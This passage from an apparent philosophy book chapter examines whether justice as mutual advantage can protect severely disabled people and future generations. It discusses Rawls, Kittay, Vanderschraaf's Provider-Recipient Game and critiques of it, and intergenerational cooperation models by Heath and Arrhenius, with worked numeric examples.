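Suppose a warehouse has ten workers who can read and two who can't. Orders arrive as printed lists, so the readers fill 12 an hour each, or 120 in total, and the other two fill none. The firm could instead put lights on the shelves to show which item to pick. If everyone then fills 11 orders an hour, the total rises to 132, and the readers gain as long as the other two accept the pay for fewer than 12 orders between them. But if everyone fills only 9 an hour, the total falls to 108. The readers as a group then lose however the workers divide the pay, although the other two go from filling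 no orders to filling 18.

When the lights slow the readers down, choosing between lists and lights means deciding whose interests should count more. Allen Buchanan thinks this is clearly a question of justice. Justice as reciprocity specifies what people who can contribute under a given system owe one another, but he argues that it can't be used to judge whether the system unjustly excludes others. In *The Limits of Reciprocity*, Schmidtz (2012) replies that no single principle covers all of justice, and that much of what people are due comes from other people rather than from society's basic institutions. He agrees, though, that a theory of justice should address those institutions.

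A strict contractarian can answer by making the choice of system part of the bargain. The readers would then accept the lights if everyone could fill 11 orders an hour with them, and keep the lists if the rate would be only 9. This settles the matter, but it lets people who are already useful decide whether others can become useful too. It also does nothing for Tom, who could not fill orders under either system.

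### Rawls's fully cooperating citizen

Rawls thinks of society as a fair system of cooperation and asks mainly how its members should share the benefits and burdens. He assumes that they are all "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". Lowry (2018), in *Universalism, Vulnerability, and Egalitarianism*, explains that Rawls also treats people's abilities as roughly equal to simplify the problem. He postponed the question of disability, planning to drop this assumption after showing that his theory worked in the simpler case.

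The postponement affects who counts as worst off under Rawls's principles. He allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group, but he identifies that group mainly by income and similar social goods. A woman who uses a wheelchair then counts as no worse off than a neighbour with the same income, even if she has to spend much of hers on getting around. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013), many philosophers see disability as a paradigm case of unchosen disadvantage. Postponing it is therefore awkward for Rawls, who objects to letting luck decide how much people get.

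Rawls thinks we owe justice to anyone who has two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form a conception of their own good, regardless of how much they contribute. Allen Buchanan reports that Rawls confirmed this to him in conversation. This view would protect a man who is completely paralysed but can still think about how he wants to live and what he owes to others.

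Tom has neither of the moral powers. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says that having them is enough for a claim to justice, but he avoids saying that it is necessary. Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, points out that Rawls's reason for this caution is practical. Rawls thought that withholding justice from people who seemed to lack the powers would put just institutions at too much risk, which resembles Carruthers's slippery slope argument. This reasoning gives other people a reason to treat Tom as if he had a claim to justice, but it doesn't show that he has one.

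### Dependency and care

The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, thinks a theory of justice should not start with independent adults. In *Love's Labor* (1999), she points out that everyone begins life completely dependent on others and that many people become dependent again through illness or old age. If she is right, Rawls has postponed the question of dependency even though it affects everyone.

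Kittay is also concerned with caregivers, most of whom are women. A mother who has to feed, wash and watch over her adult daughter has less time to earn a living, so she depends on other people herself. She also has little power to bargain with them, because she can't threaten to stop caring for her daughter. A contract between independent adults can overlook both the mother and the daughter.

Kittay calls her alternative *doulia*, after the doula who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. Neither the baby nor the mother returns the care to the person who gave it. Kittay thinks society should support carers in a similar way, because everyone has needed care to survive. Whoever looks after Tom therefore has a claim to support, and Tom has a claim to care because he needs it.

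This is a kind of reciprocity, since people who have received care help to provide it for others, but it is not mutual advantage. A healthy man of forty already received care as a child and can't lose it by refusing to support Tom's carer. He may want to be sure of care in his old age, but he could get that from an arrangement that excludes Tom. Kittay can say that he is taking advantage of other people's work, but that gives a selfish man no reason to stop.

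### Insurance and indirect benefits

Becker (2005), in *Reciprocity, Justice, and Disability*, tries to include disabled people in a theory that still appeals to self-interest. His notion of reciprocity includes more than direct exchange. Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, report his argument that rational bargainers would provide for disability because it might happen to them or to people they love. Becker also thinks self-interest is the widest common ground among people who disagree about what makes a life good.

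Suppose 51 adults know that an accident will leave one of them needing care that takes 10 units of food a year to provide. None of them knows who it will be. If the other 50 each give 0.2 units a year, that will be enough. A selfish person has good reason to join, since he gives up very little and avoids the risk of being left without care.

Tom was disabled before anyone could offer him insurance. Including him in the scheme would double each person's payment to 0.4 units without protecting the payers against any further risk to themselves, so a selfish insurer would have no reason to cover him. Adults who expect to have children do have a reason to cover disabilities present from birth, because they might have a child like Tom. But they could limit this cover to the children of people who pay, and Tom may have no parents who can pay for him.

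Becker's argument therefore works best for people who become disabled later in life and for those whom contributors love or expect to have as children. It is still a theory of mutual advantage, and it shows that selfish people would provide much more care than one might expect. It includes Tom only if a contributor cares about him or if a policy that excluded him would be too difficult to write.

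Beaudry considers other ways severely disabled people might benefit everyone else. They create jobs for carers, encourage societies to develop better medicine, and remind people of their own vulnerability. He objects that a society might get the first two benefits in some other way. If people only wanted jobs, they could set up a factory to make yoga mats. To explain why they should pay for care instead, we need a further reason to care for disabled people, and a purely selfish person might not accept it.

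### Trust in place of bargaining

Silvers and Francis think the trouble comes from imagining the social contract as a bargain. People who bargain must understand what they want, argue for it and offer something in return. Many severely disabled people can't do these things, but nearly all of them can trust. Silvers and Francis adopt Annette Baier's account, on which trusting someone means giving them power over something you care about, confident that they won't use it to do harm. They say Sesha can clearly trust people and withdraws her trust from those who don't deserve it.

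Silvers and Francis use Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. The farmer whose corn ripens later would have to help his neighbour first, then depend on the neighbour to help him. He refuses because he doesn't trust the neighbour, and both lose the benefits of working together. Silvers and Francis observe that the farmer can't bear to be briefly in a position that many disabled people are always in. People would be less afraid of depending on others if they saw that those who already do are treated well.

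In Silvers and Francis's argument, disabled people have an active part in cooperation. People may keep a promise only because they fear punishment for breaking it, so how they treat someone who can neither reward nor punish them reveals more about their character. Silvers and Francis conclude that treating disabled people well helps to create a climate of trust that benefits everybody.

One worry is that trusting people are easy to exploit. Silvers and Francis reply that exploitation destroys the trust on which cooperation depends. Their example is sheltered workshops, which employed disabled people separately from other workers, often for much lower pay. Silvers and Francis cite figures showing that workers with cognitive impairments earned about four times as much in ordinary workplaces as similarly disabled workers did in sheltered ones. Critics argued that the workshops weakened disabled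 people's confidence in the labour system and in the country's democratic principles.

Beaudry questions whether the trust that holds a large society together is the same as the trust between Sesha and the people who care for her. I may trust a supplier to deliver because I know he fears losing my business, and I learn little about that from how he treats Sesha. Silvers and Francis's argument requires a real connection between how people treat the powerless and how they treat useful partners. Such a connection may well exist in many communities, but a selfish person has reason to care about it only where it does.

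Tom is also a difficult case for them. They think babies and many animals can trust, so they don't think trust requires language or calculation. But they say that people in very deep comas presumably can't trust, because they can't respond to others at all. Tom is conscious, and if he feels safer when a familiar person holds him, he may trust without showing it. If he never responds to other people, even inwardly, he can't be a party to trust. Other people's kindness to him might still make them seem trustworthy, but kindness to a helpless animal might have the same effect.

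Silvers and Francis go somewhat beyond mutual advantage. They expect people to benefit from living in a trusting society, though not necessarily from each person they help. They also want the contract to make people care more about one another and less about their own gain. Gauthier could accept the first part of this, but he couldn't assume from the start that people have such concern.

### Contribution through relationships

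Christie Hartley, in *Justice for the Disabled* (2009), keeps the idea that members of society should contribute but broadens what counts as a contribution. Society depends on families and friendships as well as on paid work. A woman with a severe cognitive disability may never have a job, but she can give affection, respond to other people and help shape a relationship. Hartley considers this enough if she can recognise others as living beings who respond to her and can communicate with them, even without words.

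Hartley's account includes Sesha and many other people whom a bargaining theory would exclude. It also describes their lives more accurately than a theory that treats them only as recipients of care. But it leaves Tom out because his condition prevents him from playing the active part in a relationship that Hartley requires, even though his mother may love him and find that caring for him gives her life meaning.

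Hartley presents her view as a form of contractualism, and it would be hard to turn it into a theory of mutual advantage. Suppose Sesha's company is worth more to her mother than Sesha's care costs. A stranger who never meets Sesha gets none of this benefit, so he has no selfish reason to pay towards her care. Hartley can say that he owes Sesha justice as a fellow member of society, but that relies on an ideal of equal membership which he may not share.

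### Changing when cooperation matters

Cynthia Stark, in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice* (2007), keeps the meaning of cooperation but changes the stage at which Rawls's theory assumes that everyone cooperates. Rawls has the parties choose general principles first and then design a constitution to fit them. Stark thinks the parties can assume that everyone cooperates while they choose principles for dividing what cooperation produces, but should drop that assumption when they write the constitution, which has to guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living.

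Stark includes Tom without claiming that he contributes. He gets a right to a social minimum, while the principle that favours the worst-off group still applies only to those who cooperate. But a minimum protects people from having too little, not from every unfair disadvantage. In Lowry's example, two people have equal wealth, but one must spend much of her housing budget on adapting her home because builders have ignored her needs. If her home is still good enough, she has her minimum, even though she has less than the other person for no good reason.

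People who know that they can work have no selfish reason to guarantee a minimum to those who never will. Stark's argument therefore needs Rawls's method of choosing without knowing one's own position, which means it is not a theory of mutual advantage. Lister objects more generally that proposals to bring disabled people in at a later stage seem ad hoc, because they rest mostly on the conviction that disabled people have legitimate claims and very little on the theory itself.

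### Potential and willingness

Sophia Wong argues in *Duties of Justice to Citizens with Cognitive Disabilities* (2009) that we should see people with cognitive disabilities as having the potential for the two moral powers, and that society owes them the conditions they need to develop that potential. People develop these powers with other people's help, and nobody can be sure in advance how far a particular child will get. This is a good reply to anyone who would give up on a child after an early diagnosis, since the lack of help may be part of what holds the child back.

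Wong's argument implies that we should include Tom if we are unsure about his future. If we somehow knew that no help would ever enable him to develop a sense of justice, we could still say that he has the potential because he is human, or because a cure is imaginable. But we would then no longer be using "potential" to describe what he can become. Wong's theory doesn't depend on what others gain by including someone, so it is closer to subject-centred justice than to mutual advantage.

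Lister keeps the idea that people may expect something in return for sharing fairly, but distinguishes people who are unwilling to reciprocate from those who are unable. Suppose two men contribute nothing to the harvest, one because he would rather live off his neighbours and the other because he is too disabled to work. Only the first fails to treat his neighbours as equals. Lister argues that fair sharing is meant to create a relationship in which people recognise one another as equals, and the disabled man has done nothing to damage that relationship. *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* describes this approach as an attempt to reconcile reciprocity with a fundamentally subject-centred ethic.

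On this view, a person who can't work still has a claim to a share of what others produce. Lister also thinks society must provide the services and adaptations that disabled people need to take part as equals, because otherwise they would be at the mercy of whoever helps them. He doesn't think society must spend everything it has on ever smaller improvements in the life of its most disabled member.

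Lister's theory is no longer one of mutual advantage, because people can have duties to someone who will never benefit them. But it does require the other person to be capable of mutual recognition. Lister accepts that we don't owe justice to beings who are wholly incapable of such recognition, with a possible exception for those who will develop the capacity or once had it. Babies and people with advanced dementia may therefore qualify, but Tom does not. Asking whether he would reciprocate if he could doesn't help either, because he has never been able to form an attitude towards other people on which to base an answer.

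Tom would still have some protection, because Lister thinks duties to help people in distress and to avoid causing pointless suffering do not depend on getting anything back. You have to save a drowning man even if he wouldn't have saved you. Lister also discusses Jonathan Quong's proposal that the state may force people to do their share when a duty to help requires everyone's effort. The law could then guarantee Tom food, medicine and a carer. But if his society became twice as rich and gave him no more than before, this would not be an injustice to Tom under Lister's theory, because he would have no claim to a fair share of what the others produce.

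## Can a convention among the self-interested protect those who cannot contribute?

Justice as mutual advantage seems to offer nothing to people who cannot add to the cooperative surplus. The vulnerability objection is that the theory gives these people no claims, and so is not a theory of justice at all.

Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, rejects the first part of the objection. He thinks it assumes a Contribution Requirement, that only people who can and do contribute to the cooperative surplus are owed any of it, and he argues that justice as mutual advantage does not need this requirement. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, quotes Vanderschraaf's definition of the vulnerable as people "unable through their own efforts to contribute to the cooperative surplus". They include young children, old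 people with dementia, and people with severe disabilities from birth.

Like Lister, Vanderschraaf treats people who can't contribute differently from people who won't. He suggests that the rules could require contributions only from people who can make them, and still give all of those people a self-interested reason to contribute.

### The Provider-Recipient Game

Vanderschraaf supports this idea with a model he calls the Indefinitely Repeated Provider-Recipient Game, which *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) describes in detail. Members of a community meet in pairs, with a new partner each round and no fixed last round. One member of each pair is the provider, who has a good to divide, and the other is the recipient. An active recipient can accept the provider's offer or reject it, but rejecting it destroys the good for both. An inactive recipient can do neither, so he gets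 whatever the provider leaves him.

Chance determines who takes which role. Most people are sometimes providers, sometimes active recipients and sometimes inactive recipients, much as most people are healthy in some years and ill in others. But a few people, the vulnerable, are inactive in every round.

The convention that protects the vulnerable divides people into the innocent and the guilty. Everyone starts out innocent and becomes guilty by offering less than half to an innocent person. Providers offer half to anyone innocent and nothing to anyone guilty. Active recipients accept whatever an innocent provider offers and reject whatever a guilty one offers, however generous. A vulnerable person never provides anything, so he can never become guilty. A provider who gives him nothing goes unpunished in that round, but others will then refuse to help the provider when he needs it.

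This works only if people know who is guilty. To judge whether a refusal was an offence, they must also know whether the person who was refused was innocent.

### How patient do people have to be?

How patient people must be depends on the payoffs. For example, in an imaginary village of twelve people, two are permanently inactive. Each season, six of the other ten are providers, two are active recipients and two are too ill to do anything. A whole harvest is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and half a harvest is worth 7, because the first meals matter most. A provider who gives away half a harvest therefore loses 3, and the recipient gains 7.

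If providers share with everyone, all twelve villagers get 7 every season. If providers keep everything, each of the ten providers gets 10 in six seasons out of ten and nothing in the rest, an average of 6. Sharing with everyone works as a kind of insurance, and the ten providers are better off with it even though they also feed the two villagers who cannot contribute.

A provider who meets one of the two can gain 3 units by keeping the whole harvest. After that he is guilty, so he gets nothing in the seasons when he is a recipient. When he is a provider, he meets an active recipient a third of the time and loses the harvest. Otherwise he keeps all 10. His average falls to 0.6 × 2/3 × 10 = 4, so he loses 3 units in every later season. With a discount factor of δ, those losses are worth 3δ/(1 − δ) now. They are at least as large as his gain when

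3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3,

which means that δ must be at least 1/2. More generally, if a refusal gains a person g now and costs him L in each later season, he does best to share when δ ≥ g/(g + L).

The threat to withhold food from a guilty person is believable because the provider saves 3 units by carrying it out. The threat to reject a guilty provider's offer is less believable because a hungry recipient would be better off accepting even a small one. If recipients always accept tiny offers, a guilty villager keeps nearly the whole harvest whenever he has one and averages about 6 units a season. He then loses only 1 unit a season, so the convention can still hold, but only among more patient people, with δ at least 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

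A refusal may also go unnoticed, because someone like Tom can't tell the neighbours that he got nothing. If the others hear about only half of such refusals, the expected penalty for refusing is halved, and δ must be at least 2/3 even with the harsher punishment.

Within these limits, the model produces the result Vanderschraaf wants. The two have no bargaining power, yet a selfish provider has a reason to feed them, because the other villagers will stop helping him if he doesn't.

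### A better deal without them

Eriksson accepts that contributors can gain from a convention of sharing with everyone. She objects that they would gain more by sharing with everyone except the permanently inactive, as the village example shows, because the same harvest would then feed fewer people.

| Providers share with | Average for each of the ten | Average for each of the two |
|---|---|---|
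| Nobody | 6 | 0 |
| Active recipients only | 6.8 | 0 |
| Everyone | 7 | 7 |
| Everyone except the two | 7.6 | 0 |

Under the last convention, a provider meets one of the two a third of the time and then keeps the whole harvest, so he averages 8. Each of the ten therefore averages 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6.

This convention is also stable. Nobody punishes a provider for neglecting the two, so he would lose 3 units by feeding them and gain nothing. If he refuses to share with one of the ten, his average again falls to 4. That is a loss of 3.6 a season, so he does best to comply if δ is at least 3/6.6, or about 0.45. Providers therefore need slightly less patience to sustain this convention than one that includes the two.

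Vanderschraaf tested his convention on a seemingly very unfavourable case, in which a person meets only inactive recipients whenever he is a provider. That person still gains from universal sharing if he is inactive himself more than 29.29 per cent of the time. This figure assumes that payoffs rise with the square root of the share, so half a harvest is worth about 71 per cent of a whole one, almost as in the village. Eriksson replies that this is the wrong case to test. It shows that someone who often needs help can gain from a rule of helping, however often he has to give it. The vulnerability objection is about whether others would want to include people who are inactive nearly all the time.

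Excluding the two also requires the villagers to tell permanent inactivity from temporary illness. If they can't, they have to share with all inactive recipients or with none, and they do better sharing with all, which yields 7 units rather than 6.8. Eriksson thinks it is usually easy to identify people with permanent and severe disabilities, but she allows that for most of human history keeping track of such differences may not have been worth the effort. That could explain why we now feel that we should share with everyone. In the village, keeping track would not be worthwhile if it took more than 0.6 units a season from each of the ten. A society with doctors and medical records could probably do it with less.

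### Why punish neglect of the vulnerable?

The model assumes that people punish anyone who neglects the vulnerable, and Eriksson asks why self-interested people would set up such a system. She points out that the right punishments can make almost any behaviour stable. Suppose two stone statues replaced the two villagers, and the convention required a provider who drew a statue to leave half his harvest in front of it to rot. The ten would get exactly what they got before, and each would still do best to comply if δ were at least 1/2. The convention's stability therefore does not depend on whether it benefits the two villagers.

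Vanderschraaf thinks that without a Contribution Requirement, the theory may be too inclusive, because a society might then have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and certain nonhuman creatures. He regards this as the real problem for the theory. It differs less from the original objection than it seems to, because both arise because, in the model, contributors' self-interest does not settle which passive recipients they should feed.

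One could reply that universal sharing still counts as a convention of mutual advantage, because the ten are better off with it than with no sharing. An anonymous reviewer of Eriksson's paper similarly suggested that she had shown only which convention self-interested people would be more likely to choose. Eriksson answers that people who care only about their own gain would not pick the smaller of two gains, so those who include the vulnerable must have some other motive.

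She also finds Vanderschraaf inconsistent. He shares the complaint that Gauthier's proviso brings in rights from outside the theory, but the rule that people need contribute only if they can is also a moral assumption, taken from theories concerned with need or fairness. Weithman (2021), in *Justice & its motives*, similarly worries that Vanderschraaf does what he accuses other defenders of mutual advantage of doing.

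The charge may be too strong if Vanderschraaf never meant everyone to be selfish. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, notes that Vanderschraaf's general account allows people to have altruistic preferences and care about their community. This makes it much easier to explain why they would choose to include the two. But the two would then depend, like the animals in Cohen's proposal, on somebody happening to care about them.

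Another response is to count more things as contributions, such as refraining from breaking the law, which even a severely disabled person can do. Eriksson replies that if such a person could do no damage by breaking the law, the others gain nothing from his obedience. They might still include him in a truce, since they would lose nothing by doing so, but a truce would not provide him with food.

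She is equally doubtful about letting the vulnerable give love in return for support. A man might then starve because he is not very affectionate, or because the people around him are hard to love. And those who support him could treat him badly without losing their own share. In a later article in Swedish, Eriksson (2024) reviews several replies to the objection and argues that none solves the problem.

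### Justice or humanity?

Sugden had already studied a similar practice among the non-vulnerable. Before the welfare state, workers in some working-class communities in Britain took up collections for colleagues who were sick or injured. In Sugden's model, one randomly chosen worker falls sick in each period, and the others decide whether to contribute. A worker who fails to make a required contribution loses his good standing, and the others then owe him nothing if he falls sick. He can regain his standing by making a required contribution later, so this convention is more forgiving than Vanderschraaf's.

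Sugden then adds a few people who can fall sick like everyone else but can never contribute, and supposes that they are always in good standing. If there are not too many of them, self-interest is still enough to keep the others contributing. Their number also matters in the village, where if four of the twelve were permanently inactive and six still provided each season, the other eight would average 7 with universal sharing and 7.5 with none.

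Despite this result, Sugden denies that the relationship between the vulnerable and the others is mutually advantageous. He imagines mutual aid starting with agreements between pairs of self-interested people, such as Hume's two farmers, and then spreading. Someone who can give aid would never make such an agreement with someone who can't.

Vanderschraaf's defenders can answer that everyone benefits from the scheme as a whole. In the village, it raises the ten from 6 to 7 and the two from nothing to 7. But the ten could gain 1.6 units by insuring only one another, and they give up 0.6 of that to include the two. Sugden's position is stronger, because one can add a small loss to any profitable scheme, as in the scheme with the statues, and still call the whole package advantageous.

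Sugden thinks people who cannot contribute could still come to be owed aid, because an existing practice of mutual aid could easily be extended to them. The rule "everyone who is not sick should contribute" might become "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". People might also feel that it would be inhumane to exclude others from such important insurance because of a condition they can't help. Once the rule has changed, each person has a selfish reason to follow it, and people come to expect others to follow it and resent those who don't. On Hume's account, as Sugden reads it, a moral obligation consists entirely of such feelings.

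So the duty to the vulnerable is, in Hume's terms, a duty of humanity, even if self-interest helps to enforce it. Sugden adds that in the *Treatise*, "justice" is only the usual name for rules about keeping possessions, transferring them by consent and fulfilling promises. Duties of humanity have a different psychological source, but they can be equally strict. Hume thought that the rich had a moral obligation to share what they did not need with the destitute, and British law at the time required every parish to support its poor out of local taxes. Sugden therefore sees little point in asking whether the rule that protects the vulnerable is a rule of justice.

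This is a good defence of Hume, but a contractarian who derives all moral duties from mutual advantage cannot use it. If one of the ten villagers feels no humanity towards the two, Sugden can explain why that villager's neighbours blame him for wanting to exclude them, but Sugden hasn't given the villager a selfish reason to want them included.

### Impossible, uncertain or unlikely?

Some of the disagreement arises because critics make more than one charge. Van Schoelandt distinguishes the charges that a system of mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them.

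In Vanderschraaf's example, the two villagers get half of every harvest they come across, and nobody acts against his own interests. This one case is enough to refute the claim that selfish people could never maintain a convention of feeding someone who gives them nothing. However, it shows only that the vulnerable can receive the benefits of justice. Van Schoelandt follows Vanderschraaf in asking whether they will receive these benefits, and leaves aside whether anyone owes them these benefits.

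The philosopher Jeppe von Platz thinks the example does not answer the vulnerability objection. According to PhilPapers' summary of *The silver bullet* (2022), he grants that Vanderschraaf's game establishes something about some situations, but argues that the objection is that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations. A village that excludes the two would fail that requirement even if another village might feed them.

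Van Schoelandt admits that theorists of mutual advantage can't guarantee protection, so he thinks they have to argue that a guarantee is too much to demand. It is too much to demand a guarantee that people will behave justly, since no theory of justice can provide one, and we don't reject a theory because some societies ignore it. But von Platz's demand is about what people are owed, whether or not they get it. If the ten follow the last convention in the table, the two get nothing. Most of us would call that unjust, but a theorist of mutual advantage has no ground for saying so, because the ten are keeping rules that benefit each of them more than universal sharing would.

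He could say that justice applies only in certain circumstances and that dealings with the two fall outside them. That would explain why he can't condemn the ten, but it would also concede the objection. So the lack of guaranteed protection remains a problem if the theory is meant to cover everything we owe one another. It does much less damage to a theory that covers only one part of morality and leaves the rest to humanity or something similar.

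The likelihood of protection depends on the kind of vulnerability. A sleeping man can neither help nor hurt anyone, but he will wake up, and Van Schoelandt thinks the theory easily explains why he keeps his claims while he sleeps. The same goes for someone with a broken leg, and for most children if others are patient enough to wait for them to grow up. Insurance may cover people who become disabled later in life, as Becker argued, and Van Schoelandt notes that justice includes making insurers pay what they have promised.

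Tom's prospects are worse. If the village already excludes the two, no selfish villager has a reason to start feeding them, and the ten have no reason to start punishing one another for neglect. If it already includes them, no single villager can safely stop feeding them, but the ten would each gain 0.6 units a season by agreeing that neglecting the two is no longer an offence. Self-interest could sustain the inclusive convention for a long time if nobody proposes a change or if the villagers don't trust one another to make it. Van Schoelandt suggests further research into what makes inclusion more or less likely. Societies that include people like Tom may well turn out to be common, but many probably include them because enough people care what happens to them.

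## What can future people claim if they have nothing to offer the living?

Living people who lack bargaining power at least live alongside those who decide how to treat them, but people born 200 years from now will never live alongside us. We can leave future people fertile soil or poisoned water, but nothing they do can make us better or worse off. As Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice*, "We can do something for posterity but it can do nothing for us."

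The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* calls the asymmetry of power between living and future people permanent. Power can shift between people alive at the same time, but nobody born in 2226 will ever be able to retaliate against us, because we will be dead.

In 1978, Brian Barry applied Hume's circumstances of justice to future generations and remarked that "things look black" for them (quoted in Brandstedt's *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice*, 2015). He was confident that people would stay moderately selfish, but less sure that scarcity would stay moderate, since the whole human race might one day be destitute. He also thought "time's arrow" guaranteed that we and our successors would never be equal in power. Two years earlier, in *Justice and Future Generations*, Hubin had found it hard to see how people whose lives never overlap could acquire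 obligations to one another, since they can neither benefit each other nor reach even an implicit agreement.

Barry rejected the condition of equal power, so he did not conclude that we owe future people nothing. A contractarian can't reject that condition as easily, because in contractarian theory people have reason to bargain only with those who can affect them.

### An agreement handed down

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier placed the unborn outside morality, but some thirty pages later he argued that self-interest links us even to remote generations. He wrote that generations "do not march on and off the stage of life in a body". Each person deals with both older and younger people. When she settles terms with the older ones, she has to remember that she will need similar terms from the younger ones, who will need them from people younger still.

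In *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, Arrhenius (1999) illustrates the idea with a family. You want your daughter to look after you when you are old. She will later need care from a younger relative, who will provide it only if he has £10,000 in the bank. Unless you set the money aside for him, she will save her money and time for her old age and leave you to pay for care. If that care would cost you more than £10,000, you are better off providing for him, even though you will be dead before he helps anyone.

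The philosopher Kevin Sauvé objected that such a chain could never start, because if each generation saves for the next only when earlier generations have saved, none will ever save. Joseph Heath replied in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997) with a model in which people of different ages play a repeated game, so anyone who fails to do their part can lose other people's help later in life. Heath recalls in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation* (2025) that he later chose pay-as-you-go pensions, in which today's workers support today's retirees, as the clearest real example.

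Suppose Ann, Ben and Cora each represent one generation. Ann has retired, Ben is working and Cora is still a child. A worker grows 10 units of food, none of which will keep until he is old. By convention, each worker gives 3 units to the retired person, unless that person wrongly refused to give when it was her turn. Giving up 3 units lowers Ben's well-being by 3, but the same food adds 8 to the well-being of someone who would otherwise have almost nothing.

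Ann can no longer do anything for Ben, and she can't stop him from keeping the food. He pays her because Cora will soon be working. If he refuses Ann, Cora may refuse him without losing her own pension, and she will be glad to, since it saves her 3 units. Ben therefore compares a loss of 3 now with a gain of 8 about thirty years later. If δ is his discount factor for the whole thirty years, he does best to pay when

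8δ ≥ 3,

which means that δ must be at least 0.375. That is equivalent to a factor of about 0.97 a year, so Ben needs only ordinary patience.

Cora will face the same choice when Ben retires, and she will pay him because she expects a pension from her own child. Ann's pension therefore depends partly on what Ben expects of Cora, and on what Cora will expect of her child, whom Ann may never meet.

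If everyone knew which generation would be last, the pension arrangement would fail. The last workers could expect no pension, so they would pay none. The workers before them would foresee this and refuse too, and so on back to Ben. Heath answers that people do not know when the game will end, and that the discount factor can include the risk that it ends soon.

Falling birth rates make cooperation harder to sustain. If Cora's generation is half the size of Ben's and each worker still gives 3 units, each retired person gets 1.5. Suppose that is worth 5, because the first units of food matter most. Ben then gives to Ann only if δ is at least 0.6. Reglitz (2016), in *The Practice-Independence of Intergenerational Justice*, argues that this kind of cooperation is unstable, and Heath himself gives an example of how it can break down. In the 1990s, some Canadian baby boomers wanted to leave the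 national pension plan. Heath thinks this was because they had paid too little into it and expected younger workers to refuse to pay the difference.

People who save privately also depend on the young. Heath points out that what they consume in retirement has to be produced by younger people, and is not what they went without earlier. Younger people could also wipe out the savers' claims through hyperinflation. So the pension argument applies to a large part of economic life and shows that self-interest can protect old people who have no bargaining power left.

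### Harm that arrives too late

Suppose Ben can bury toxic waste in cheap barrels instead of storing it safely, which saves him 2 units of food. The barrels will leak after about 200 years, and each person alive then, seven generations from now, will lose 5 units. Ben, Cora and Cora's children will all be dead by then.

Cora could punish Ben by withholding his pension, but he has done her no harm. He also paid Ann, so Cora would lose her own pension if she refused him. The workers could change the convention so that anyone who buries waste forfeits his pension. That rule would deter Ben, but it would cost every worker 2 units and would benefit nobody alive, just as leaving food for Eriksson's stone statues benefits nobody alive. The people whom the leak eventually hurts could refuse to support their own parents, but their parents did not bury the barrels, and Ben would never know about the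 refusal.

Heath thinks future people are less helpless than this. He says each generation has "an effective threat that it can wield against all previous generations", because it can refuse to cooperate and so end cooperation among those who came before. Suppose the leak would destroy farming for good. The last farmers could expect no pensions, so they would pay none, and the refusals would spread back to Ben as before. He would lose a pension worth 8 for the sake of 2 units, so he would store the waste safely.

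This reasoning from the last step to the first is called backward induction, and Arrhenius doubts that the argument can rely on it so heavily, because all seven generations would have to be perfectly rational and trust that the others were too. In practice, Ben would probably expect Cora to support him regardless of what would happen in 200 years.

Arrhenius shows that even if backward induction works, it rules out only harms that end cooperation permanently. In his simplified version of Heath's model, four generations farm a field at any one time, and each person lives through four periods of twenty years. When x people cooperate, each of them gets 2x and anyone who cheats gets 2x + 3. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets 3. The oldest person always cheats, because she will be dead before anyone can punish her, so she gets 9 and the other three get 6 each. A person who cheats only in her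 last period gets 6 + 6 + 6 + 9 = 27. If she cheats in her first period, cooperation collapses and she gets 7 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 16.

Now the first four farmers find a fertiliser that raises the payoff from cooperating to 3x in their own period but leaves the soil useless in the fifth. If the soil never recovers, Heath's argument applies and cooperation unravels from the start. If it recovers in the sixth period, people do best to tolerate the damage. Someone born in the fourth period gets 4 + 3 + 6 + 9 = 22 if she cooperates for as long as she can gain from it, but at most 14 if she cheats at once. The first farmers keep their extra harvest, and the farmers of the sixth period can use the fertiliser again.

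The harm can also be permanent, as long as later people still gain slightly from working together. Arrhenius adds that the living can lower later people's disagreement point, for example by leaving fewer fish in the river and less game in the forest. Later people might then have to cooperate on miserable terms to survive.

Heath accepts that his argument leaves many stable arrangements possible, some very unequal. He proposes choosing among them by imagining a bargain in which the generations share the surplus roughly equally. He says self-interest doesn't determine what future people would find acceptable, so the theorist is free "to make something up". Arrhenius replies that the rough equality then comes entirely from the imagined bargain. Later generations would be irrational to refuse a poor deal when refusing leaves them with even less, and earlier generations know this. Later generations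 therefore have no better reason to hold out for fair terms than Weak had against Strong. Arrhenius concludes that the theory permits the living to enrich themselves at the expense of future people, which seems correct.

Stephen Gardiner's *A Contract on Future Generations?* argues that the usual idea of cooperation does not apply between generations, and that they face a worse problem than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both parties do better if both comply than if both cheat. But if every generation stores its waste safely, the first bears the burden and gains nothing, because no earlier generation buried waste that leaks in its lifetime. Later generations would gain from a rule that bound everyone, but whichever generation is alive can do better by exempting itself.

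The living might agree to cut emissions if someone paid them to. *The Climate-Pension Deal* (von Below, Dennig and Jaakkola 2016) adds overlapping generations to a standard model of the climate and the economy. It describes a bargain in which transfers compensate people for having cut emissions, leaving every generation better off.

The same idea could apply to the barrels. Ben stores his waste safely, and Cora adds a supplement to his pension. Her children repay her, and each generation repays the one before it until the people who escape the leak make the last payment. Each generation wants compensation for waiting, so the 2 units grow to 2/δ⁷ by the last payment. The last payers gain if that is less than 5, which requires δ to be above about 0.88, far more patience than the pension needs. The generations in between must also keep up the supplement for two centuries. Once the waste is safe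 it stays safe, so any generation of workers could gain by agreeing to drop the supplement and keep the ordinary pension. The bargain is much easier to sustain when the harm would reach the polluters' own children.

### Caring for the next generation

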